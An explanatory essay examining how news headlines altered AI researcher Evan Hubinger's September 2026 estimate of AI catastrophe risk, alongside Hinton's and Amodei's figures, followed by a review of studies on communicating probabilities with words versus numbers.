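One person's estimate should be easier to fit into a headline than a survey result, which combines a share of people, a probability and a long question. On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe on X in ten words: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Several large outlets repeated it almost exactly. Others dropped the number, moved the deadline forward by about six years or credited the estimate to someone else.

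### What Hubinger wrote

Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that day after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his resignation post drew more than 110 million views.

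*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced Hubinger's reply in full. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" After giving his estimate, he said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that he also called the risk from current models "low".

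Hubinger said that "we" believe AI "could" kill everyone, but gave the number only as his personal opinion. The number is a minimum, so it fits an estimate of 11% as well as one of 60%. He almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, though a very literal reader might think he meant the chance that it becomes able to do so, because his "it" refers back to a sentence with "could".

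### Ten headlines

The ten headlines in the table below come from very different outlets. Among large American news organizations, CBS News ran *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Fox Business ran McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). Among technology sites, Tom's Hardware ran *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and others ran Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) and Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026).

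Maxwell wrote for SFist, a San Francisco news site. Newsradio 600 KOGO, a San Diego radio station, published *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026). The other articles are *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) from The News International in Pakistan, *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026) from Thairath Online in Thailand, and *Shut It Down* from Briefly News in South Africa.

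| Source | Number | Inequality sign | Verb | Time span | Speaker | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | 10% | ">" | "could kill" | "within the next decade" | Hubinger, personally | None |
| Tom's Hardware | 10% | "more than" | "could kill" | "in the next 10 years" | Anthropic safety researcher | None |
| McGreevy, Fox Business | 10% | "over" | "chance to kill" | "within next decade" | Anthropic researcher | None |
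| Thairath Online | 10% | "over" | "could exterminate" | "within next decade" | Anthropic researcher | None, but one in the text |
| CBS News | 10% | "more than" | "could kill" | None | Anthropic researcher | None |
| Briefly News | 10% | "more than" | "chance of killing" | None | "Former Anthropic employee" | None |
| Maxwell, SFist | 10% | Missing | "chance of killing" | "within 10 years" | Anthropic researcher | None, but one in the text |
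| Chen, Auton AI News | 10% | Missing | "kills" | "by 2030" | Jacob Coxon | None |
| Leong, HotHardware | None | None | "could kill" | "by 2036" | Anthropic safety researcher who quit | None |
| The News International | None | None | "could kill" | None | "Anthropic researchers" | None |
| Newsradio 600 KOGO | None | None | "could kill" | "soon" | Anthropic researcher | None |

Seven of the ten headlines include the number, and five of those make clear that it is a minimum. Of those five, Tom's Hardware, Fox Business and Thairath Online also include the ten-year time span and the right speaker. Two headlines that aren't in the table include all four details, PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and, in Chinese, Sina's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (2026).

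This set is hand-picked, and it includes some of the smaller sites because they made unusual mistakes. The counts therefore can't show how often headlines in general changed the estimate.

The Fox Business headline is more accurate than KOGO's but longer, at 15 words to nine. KOGO, which tagged its article "ai-assisted", gave both the figure and the time span in the page's description. CBS News put the time span in its first sentence but not in its headline. A user of the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, lamplighter (2026), copied both the headline and that sentence in *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'*, so readers there got the complete estimate.

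### "10%", "could" and "non-zero"

Maxwell and Chen turned "more than 10%" into "10%". This change can only understate the estimate, as when reporters gave the climate panel's "95% or more" as 95%. The size of the error depends on Hubinger's exact estimate, which he didn't give. If it is 12%, the change hardly matters, but if it is 30%, the headline figure is only a third of his estimate.

CBS News, Tom's Hardware, Thairath Online and PinkNews all wrote that there was a chance AI "could" kill all humans, which states the uncertainty twice. Taken literally, the phrase gives the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, not the chance that it will. A reader might also discount the risk twice, once for "10%" and again for "could". Most readers probably ignore the repetition, though nobody seems to have tested this. Sina avoided it by writing that the probability of AI exterminating humanity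 was over 10%.

Dropping the number but keeping "could" is a bigger change. Most people in Kucharski's quiz took "could happen" to mean more than 10%, but some readers may have understood only that extinction is possible.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) made the estimate sound smaller by reporting that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase covers any chance above 10%, but also a chance of one in a billion. On the same day, Axios gave Hubinger's figure as "over 10%" in its article about the extinction debate. Another Axios article, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), quoted his figure in the text but left it out of the headline. Regular Axios readers could therefore have seen the same estimate as a number, as "non-zero" and as "could".

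Vague wording can be fairly accurate. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* described a "double-digit risk" of extinction within a decade. That phrase covers 10–99%, almost the same range as Hubinger's ">10%".

### How "the next decade" became "by 2030"

Coxon, Hubinger and their colleague Samuel Marks, who posted the same night, each gave a different time span. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", or around 2030. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years".

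Axios summarized all three as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon and probably Marks but is shorter than Hubinger's time span. The New Indian Express headline similarly described Hubinger as a "safety executive" who backs Coxon's claim that AI could kill us by the end of the decade. Hubinger did write that Coxon was correct, so the headline is defensible as long as no number appears beside it. The article itself, from the news agency AFP, correctly applied his number to the next decade.

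Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reasonably converted Coxon's "end of the decade" to 2030, although Coxon was describing what AI developers believe. The date is wrong when it is attached to Hubinger's number, as in Chen's "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030".

In her critical essay *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) also quoted Hubinger's estimate exactly. A few sentences later, she reworded it as a greater than 10% chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030".

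Chen and Shendruk may have merged Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, but the date could also have come from a misread phrase. Below its headline, The News International wrote that AI could cause human extinction "within the decade". Without "next", the phrase is easy to read as "before this decade ends", which another writer could turn into "by 2030". Nothing shows which explanation is right for either writer.

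The difference is large. Suppose Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10% and the yearly risk stayed constant. The chance of extinction within t years would then be

1 − 0.9^(t/10)

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance within the next decade means a 3.4% chance by the start of 2030 and a 4.4% chance by the end of it. A 10% chance by 2030 would imply roughly a 22–27% chance over ten years. "10% by 2030" therefore implies more than twice the risk of "10% within the next decade" over the same period.

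Constant risk is only a convenient assumption. Hubinger thinks current models pose little danger and worries about systems that improve themselves, so his estimate for 2030 depends on when he expects such systems to arrive. He could put it close to zero or close to his ten-year figure without contradicting himself.

Leong attached the date to the wrong person, but correctly replaced "the next decade" with "by 2036". The year would still be right if someone repeated the headline in 2028, when "within the next decade" would seem to run until 2038.

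### Whose estimate, and under what conditions?

Several writers mixed up Hubinger and Coxon. Chen's headline attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, although the article credits Hubinger. Leong's headline attributes Hubinger's time span to Coxon and calls Coxon a safety researcher, although he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Briefly News makes the reverse mistake, calling Hubinger a former employee in both its headline and its article.

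These mistakes affect how readers judge the estimate. Someone who resigned in protest can speak more freely, but readers may suspect a grudge. Someone who still works at the company may know more about its latest models, but some readers will suspect marketing. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or an attempt by Anthropic to promote itself before selling shares to the public.

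The News International attributed the warning that "AI could kill all humans" to "Anthropic researchers". The plural is partly justified, since Hubinger wrote "we" and both Coxon and Marks expressed the same fear. Axios, which quoted all three, had a similar reason to write "insiders". But only Hubinger gave the number, so it would be wrong to attribute that to several people.

Open Magazine attributed its "double-digit risk" to "some experts" who "privately fear" it. If this refers to Hubinger's estimate, the magazine presented one person's public post as a private fear shared by several experts. The word "privately" may come from Coxon, who wrote that senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

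The writer Cal Newport went further. His headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attributed the statement to the whole company and presented a forecast as a threat. He then quoted Hubinger's post, so readers who continued past the headline could see the difference.

The word that introduces an estimate can change how certain it sounds. The Fox Business article has a second title, shown in web browsers, in which a "senior Anthropic official admits" that the risk of extinction "is greater than 10 percent". "Admits" makes the estimate sound like a fact, whereas Hubinger had written "I personally think", which made clear that the number was his opinion. PinkNews kept the content of the estimate but put its own paraphrase in quotation marks, so readers couldn't tell which words were Hubinger's.

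Two outlets added a condition that isn't in the post. Thairath Online wrote that the risk would exceed 10% "if development continues without controls", and Maxwell's summary gave a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". These additions lower the overall estimate, though they sound harmless, perhaps because anyone worried about AI would presumably agree that safeguards help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that development continues without controls, and that controls would prevent extinction. A 10% risk without controls would then mean an overall risk of 5%. For the overall risk to be 10%, the risk without controls would have to be 20%.

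### Did Geoffrey Hinton raise his odds?

All ten headlines kept the outcome Hubinger described, the death of all humans. Marks had written that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but Fortune (2026) ended the quotation at "extinction". Retellings of an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, have changed both the outcome and the direction in which his opinion was moving.

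In December 2024 Hinton appeared on an episode of the BBC radio program Today guest-edited by Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister. According to the Guardian, the interviewer asked whether Hinton had changed his analysis of a possible AI apocalypse and the one-in-ten chance of it happening. Hinton answered "Not really" and put the chance at 10% to 20%. When Javid remarked that the number was going up, Hinton replied "If anything".

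The Guardian wrote in its headline that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. A 10% chance is odds of 9 to 1 against and 20% is 4 to 1 against, so part of his new range did imply shorter odds. By saying "If anything", he also accepted that his estimate might have risen slightly. But the headline left out his first words, "Not really". A fairer summary would have been that his estimate was about the same, or perhaps a little higher.

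The quoted answers also leave out the outcome and the deadline. In conversation, people usually take these from the question, so a reporter who quotes only the answer has to supply them. "Apocalypse" could mean extinction or the collapse of civilization.

Hinton also gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems would take over, in an interview with CBS in April 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported his estimate as a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Takeover and extinction would have the same probability only if AI systems that took over always killed everyone and AI could cause extinction in no other way. If takeover led to extinction half the time, a 10–20% chance of takeover would mean a 5–10% chance of extinction by that route.

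Other researchers distinguish between these outcomes. The same Axios article quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and adds that in that case "most people could die". He is fairly confident about the loss of control, but he describes the deaths only as possible and doesn't include everyone.

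Hinton has used his figure loosely himself, so journalists aren't solely responsible for the confusion about it. In 2024 he explained that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%, and that he gave 10–20% to take account of people who were less worried. The range therefore partly reflected other people's opinions, which nobody could tell from "Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%". Axios's explainer did include an important qualification from Hinton, who told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

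### Dario Amodei's "really, really badly"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an estimate for a broader outcome in a podcast interview in October 2023. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. The estimate covered several dangers, including a model going wrong by itself, people or countries misusing one, and AI provoking conflict between them. In September 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

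Both of Amodei's statements cover outcomes other than extinction. A war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and a permanent dictatorship might be one too. His figures therefore give only an upper limit on his probability of extinction.

Amodei's numbers came to appear beside extinction estimates largely because the term p(doom) covers both extinction and the outcome he described. In its article on the extinction debate, Axios argued that other influential people had long shared Hubinger's position. It listed Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Amodei's 25%. Axios quoted Amodei's phrase "really, really badly", so a careful reader could see that his estimate wasn't specifically for extinction. But the list made him look more pessimistic about extinction than Hinton, which can't be inferred from estimates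 of different outcomes.

Axios's explainer replaced Amodei's words with "a catastrophic outcome" and used his older range of 10–25%, though it warned readers that people mean different things by "doom". Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then listed "10–25%" beside Amodei's name in a table that left out his wording. The table therefore presented his range as an estimate of extinction, although the numbers had not changed.

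Such lists also make disagreement among experts look clearer than it is. In Axios's explainer, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of that gap must be real disagreement. But different definitions of doom could explain the whole difference between closer estimates, such as Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25%.

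### Higher, lower or only vaguer?

Writers who retold Hubinger's, Hinton's and Amodei's estimates usually copied the digits or left them out rather than changing them. But Axios gave Elon Musk's estimate as "as high as 20%" in one article and "around 20%" in another, while Shendruk gave it as 10–30%. The sources don't show whether these figures come from different statements by Musk.

The details attached to a number changed more than the number itself. Graeber and colleagues similarly found that people retelling economic forecasts aloud preserved the claim much better than the signs of its reliability. With Hubinger's estimate, writers most often changed or dropped the time span, doing so in five of the ten headlines even if Leong's 2036 counts as correct. With Hinton's and Amodei's, the outcome changed most. "Kill all humans" is short, specific and shocking, so writers had good reason to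 quote it. "Really, really badly" is hard to compare with anything, which may be why writers replaced it with "catastrophic" or put it under "p(doom)".

Moving the deadline to 2030 and turning takeover or catastrophe into extinction made the estimates more alarming. Removing "more than", adding a condition about safeguards and writing "non-zero" made Hubinger's less alarming. Dropping the number or the time span made the estimate vaguer, so how alarming it sounds depends on what each reader assumes. Chen's headline lowered the estimate by removing ">" and raised it by shortening the deadline. If Hubinger's own figure is close to 10%, shortening the deadline changed the estimate far more than removing ">" did.

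The changes also didn't always suit the writer's argument. Shendruk thinks the numbers are worthless and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", yet she made Hubinger's warning more urgent than he had. She probably did so through haste or a lapse of memory rather than a wish to frighten people. Nobody has measured what readers believed after seeing these headlines, so the effects described here are inferences from the wording.

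Axios also offered a new version of the 2023 airplane comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning, just before takeoff, of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft "ends in catastrophe". This fits Hubinger's estimate better than the earlier version fitted the survey, because it has one expert and the danger lies in future models. But it changes "more than 10%" to "one in ten" and the death of all humans to a "catastrophe", and it omits the ten-year time span.

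## Does giving numbers, or defining the words, keep estimates intact?

Hubinger posted a number, so headline writers could copy it. Many official forecasters instead write "likely" or "unlikely" and define these words in a table. In experiments, about half of readers never opened the table. Readers' estimates were much closer to the intended chance when the sentence itself included the number, though many were still wrong.

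### How a defined word list works

A defined word list, like Kent's table, assigns a numeric range to each probability word. A reader who knows the list can recover the range but not the author's exact number.

The table compares three lists. The UN climate panel's list comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence agencies follow the list in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). The third list is NATO's, which Mandel and Irwin used in an experiment reported in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021).

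| Word | UN climate panel | US intelligence | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | Above 90% |

An 85% chance is "likely" in a climate report but "very likely" in a US intelligence report. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" in a US intelligence report, but the same phrase in a climate report means a chance of 10% or less, so copying it from one to the other would lower the estimate.

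The climate panel's ranges also overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* that readers may wrongly assume "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. The lowest term on the US list, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%, so the list has no term for estimates below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI. On the climate panel's list, that estimate would be "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%).

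The range a list gives for a word defines the word and doesn't show how unsure the author is. US analysts write "likely" whether they are confident that a chance is close to 75% or think it could be anywhere from 60 to 80%. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may mistake the official range for the author's own uncertainty. Authors with enough information can avoid this by following Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice to give a specific range, such as 90–95%, instead of the word.

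### Readers pull extreme words towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the climate panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, highest and best number they thought the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. Another also saw the panel's list of definitions for the probability words and could reopen it with a click. The other two groups saw a numeric range beside each of those words.

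Access to the list helped only a little. Of the ranges that people gave for "likely", "unlikely" and their stronger forms, 6% lay entirely within the official range without the list, and 13.5% did with it. About half of the people with the list gave a range for "very unlikely" that started above 10%, the top of the official range.

The wording of the sentences may have caused some of these misreadings. The researchers reworded four sentences to get enough unlikely events, which left three of them with a double negative. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number for a low chance. But the "very likely" sentences didn't have this problem, and even for those, only 6% of the people with the list gave a range that fitted the definition.

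Readers who saw numbers in the sentence gave narrower ranges and stayed further from 50%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger test of this format, with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. They read eight IPCC sentences, either with the list available or with the range printed after each probability word. The table shows how often their estimates fell within the official range.

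| Phrase | Official range | Word, with list available | Word and range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |
| Average | | 27% | 40% |

People in every country gave estimates closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Printing the numbers doubled the success rate for the two extreme phrases, but 60% of all estimates still fell outside the intended range. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some participants' beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers. If so, some of the misses reflect disagreement with the panel rather than misunderstanding.

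Translation adds to the problem. In *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers departed further from the panel's list than British readers did, and their answers varied more. In the 24-country study, adding numbers made answers more similar across languages.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the panel's summaries, saw no reason to change. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that nobody had seriously objected. But people can accept a term without agreeing on what it means, as Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

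### Would better definitions help?

Budescu also recommends changing the ranges to match ordinary usage, so that "likely" might mean 60–85%. He and his colleagues worked out such ranges from Americans' answers and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of those readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the panel's ranges.

Some of this gain may come from making the ranges wider. The panel's "very unlikely" covers only ten percentage points, and a wider range would include more answers but give readers less information. Extending "very unlikely" to 20% might fit ordinary usage better, but the same phrase would then describe both a 2% and a 20% risk of disaster.

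### Where to put the numbers

Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the US intelligence list. They asked 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to read eight statements from US intelligence reports and give their lowest, best and highest estimates of the number each probability word stood for.

Their main measure was overlap, which is the width shared by the reader's range and the official range, divided by the total width the two cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

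| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the list | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with a range that pops up under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up did little, partly because many people ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link opened the list, and on average they did so for two of the eight statements. Among people who used these tools at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. Those people may already have been more careful readers, so the tools may not have caused even these small gains.

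When readers had a list to consult, 64% of their best estimates fell within the US ranges, compared with 27% for the climate panel's. The US ranges don't overlap, and most of them are closer to ordinary usage. Readers may also have had weaker opinions about the subjects of intelligence reports than about the climate. The two studies recruited different people, so the gap doesn't reflect only the quality of the lists.

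### Do the numbers need words beside them?

Unlike the other experiments, Mandel and Irwin's included a numeric range with no word. They showed 1,202 Americans and Canadians NATO's list, followed by a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some participants read the chance that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), some as the matching range (60–90% or 10–40%), and some as both.

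With the word alone, 40% of best estimates fell within NATO's range, compared with 69% when the range was given, with or without the word. Two other measures of agreement showed the same pattern, so adding the word to the range did not improve agreement.

People who saw only a word barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", even though they had just seen the list. The median answer for both was about 50%. Almost a quarter of these people answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only a range. Words still did worse after Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%, which some people say when they mean "I don't know".

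Some readers may have given this answer because the forecast was about "half of these civilians" and they mistook that share for the chance, as people did with the climate panel's "95%". The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how badly people read "likely". In Kucharski's quiz, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were more than 50 points apart.

The definitions also made surprisingly little difference. Some of the people who saw only words got NATO's five terms in order, without the numbers. Their best estimates fitted the official ranges about as well as those of people who got the full list, though their own ranges fitted slightly less well.

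This was an easy test of numerical forecasts, because the forecast stayed on the screen and readers only had to repeat it. Even so, nearly a third gave a best estimate outside the range shown. They may have been inattentive or influenced by their own opinion of the forecast, and no format can do much to prevent either.

### Do numbers look too exact?

Organizations often avoid percentages because they fear readers will think the estimates are based on more knowledge than they are. According to a history in a CIA journal, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main report series in 1976. Directive 203 still required words nearly four decades later.

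A longer trial in Canada suggests that resistance can fade. Wintle and colleagues recount that Barnes had his intelligence unit add a score out of ten to its forecasts from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first, especially to percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgments. This is encouraging, but Barnes had promoted the change himself and had no comparison group.

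A range such as "5–15%" expresses more uncertainty than "10%", and an author can add a best estimate to show where in the range the chance probably lies. Mandel and Irwin favor single numbers or ranges without probability words, partly because a range could then express the author's uncertainty instead of defining a word. However, Dhami and Mandel report that people prefer single numbers to ranges for food safety risks, and that some policymakers have asked for single numbers. People who retell a range therefore have a reason to reduce it to one number.

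Readers also need to know how good the evidence is, which ranges and probability words don't show. The climate panel rates this separately, on a confidence scale from "very low" to "very high". ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. That may help people who read the original report, but anyone who quotes only one of the sentences will omit either the probability or the confidence level.

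### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. All participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. One group read nothing more. Another also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)", and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows how trustworthy each group found the number and the people who produced it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

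| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| Numeric range | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| Vague statement | 4.02 | 4.55 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number, and its effect on trust in the source was small enough to be due to chance. The vague statement slightly lowered trust in both.

A follow-up study with 2,309 people in the UK included a forecast that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no clear effect on trust. The vague statement again reduced trust in the number, but not in its source. People considered the forecast less certain than a figure for the past week, but no less trustworthy.

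*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found no sign that people react worse to uncertainty about subjects on which they already have strong opinions. People's earlier beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. The experiments covered subjects such as immigration and climate change, and one ran on the BBC News website.

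But Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths was a range instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research on environmental risks in which 25–49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

A small loss of trust in a number may also be appropriate. Someone who learns that the true figure could be from 10% to 34% should rely on "17%" a little less. But these experiments mostly used ranges from data and statistical models, so people may react differently to a range that expresses only someone's judgment.

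### Readers who struggle with percentages

Another argument for words is that many people have trouble with numbers, but using words didn't remove that disadvantage in the experiments by Wintle and colleagues and by Mandel and Irwin. Most of the formats included probability words, and people who did better on a test of basic number skills still gave answers closer to the official ranges (correlations of about 0.2).

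Dhami and Mandel conclude that communicators are wrong to think words are especially helpful to people with weak number skills. The correlations support this, but they can't show whether such people benefit from numbers as much as everyone else does.

Some people may not connect probability words with numbers at all. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 11% of those who saw only a word gave about 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other formats. People who answered this way scored no worse on the number test than the others.

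### Chances below 10%

Small chances are especially hard to convey in words. Even when the sentence included the range, two-thirds of the estimates for "very unlikely" in the 24-country study were above 10%. Dhami and Mandel describe a study of drug side effects in which people overestimated low chances, such as 2 in 100, more when they saw only words than when they also saw exact numbers.

The wrong word can also make a small number seem larger. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read that a side effect was "common" and affected "up to 1 in 10" patients, while others read only "up to 1 in 10". Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw "common" overestimated it by far more, and their answers varied more.

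In Mandel and Irwin's own experiment, putting a word beside the number did no harm. The difference may be that "unlikely" fits a range of 10–40%, whereas many people take "common" to mean much more than 10%.

"Up to 1 in 10" is also vague, since it includes 1 in 50. Ranges that show both ends seem to work better. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people's estimates moved less towards the middle when they saw "0–33%" instead of "<33%".

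Knapp's results don't show whether "1 in 10" works better than "10%", because both versions used "1 in 10". Karger and colleagues' experiment on existential risk doesn't show this either, because it changed more than the format. Dhami and Mandel report that doctors' preference for words over "1 in X" weakens when a side effect is more severe, but this doesn't show what patients understand.

Official lists create another difficulty by describing small chances with words, such as "unlikely", that focus attention on the event not happening. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied the effects of such words in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, people took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. Yet 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed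 with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

In another experiment, people read about the chance of 3°C of warming. Those who saw "10–33%" paid more attention to the possibility that it would happen, and thought more scientists agreed, than those who saw "unlikely", but they were not more worried. However, in a computer game that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than that it had "a small probability".

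### What the next person hears

Nearly all of these experiments measured what readers understood, not what they would tell someone else. A person who understands "unlikely (20–45%)" may still repeat only "unlikely", as many journalists did with the climate panel's terms.

The results of Wintle and colleagues give a rough idea of the cost. Best estimates fell within the official range 82% of the time with brackets and 59% of the time without. Suppose a quarter of people keep the brackets when they retell a forecast, about the share who repeated the confidence percentage in Graeber and colleagues' experiment, and the rest copy only the word. The next readers' success rate would then be

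0.25 × 82% + 0.75 × 59% ≈ 65%

That is no better than the pop-up achieved.

An estimate given only as a number could stay intact longer, because people who retell it have no official word to copy instead. They can still choose their own word, and in Salmen and colleagues' short chains of retelling, distortion did not grow for either format. Neither a number nor a word list keeps the time span or the event intact, and reporters who retold the AI estimates changed these more often than the digits.

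## Should estimates of AI catastrophe be given as numbers, words or both?

When people repeat an estimate, they are more likely to keep a number unchanged than a word, but that helps only if the number was worth giving. After Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of "more than 10%" in September 2026, several writers argued that nobody should publish such figures. Meanwhile his employer, Anthropic, was describing the risk from its own models with words such as "low" in its official reports.

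### Does a percentage imply knowledge that nobody has?

The engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic at least had earlier outbreaks to study. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he objects to publishing them. He asks employees of AI companies to explain what could go wrong without attaching a number.

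Gold adds that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. This point is weaker, because if nobody can be an expert on extinction from AI, a longer career wouldn't help. Geoffrey Hinton, who has had a very long career, also gives similar odds.

Shendruk thinks such numbers get their authority from the speaker's reputation, because no data support them. She doesn't think averaging them helps. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, and she calls the combined result "a single baseless number". She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar case. They think forecasters have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches about AI more credible than anyone else's.

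These are good reasons to distrust the figure, but they also apply to warnings in words. If Hubinger had written only that AI "could" kill everyone, readers would still have known his job and assumed that he knew something they didn't. They would probably also have supplied their own number, since people in Kucharski's quiz read "could happen" as about 40% on average. Gold's advice would remove the false precision, but it might leave some readers with a higher estimate than the speaker's.

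### Does the number spread fear?

In *The contagion of fear*, Bryan Cantrill (2026), who builds computers, compares warnings of AI catastrophe to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends announced in a crowded computer lab that a virus was spreading. Students panicked and lost work in the week before finals, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they confessed. Cantrill concludes that when experts spread fear, it travels faster than any evidence, and the number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence.

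Some experimental evidence supports that last worry, since people who hear the same verbal forecast twice tend to become more convinced. The prank is also a poor comparison because Cantrill knew there was no virus. Hubinger says he believes what he wrote, and someone who sincerely thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster has a reason to mention it.

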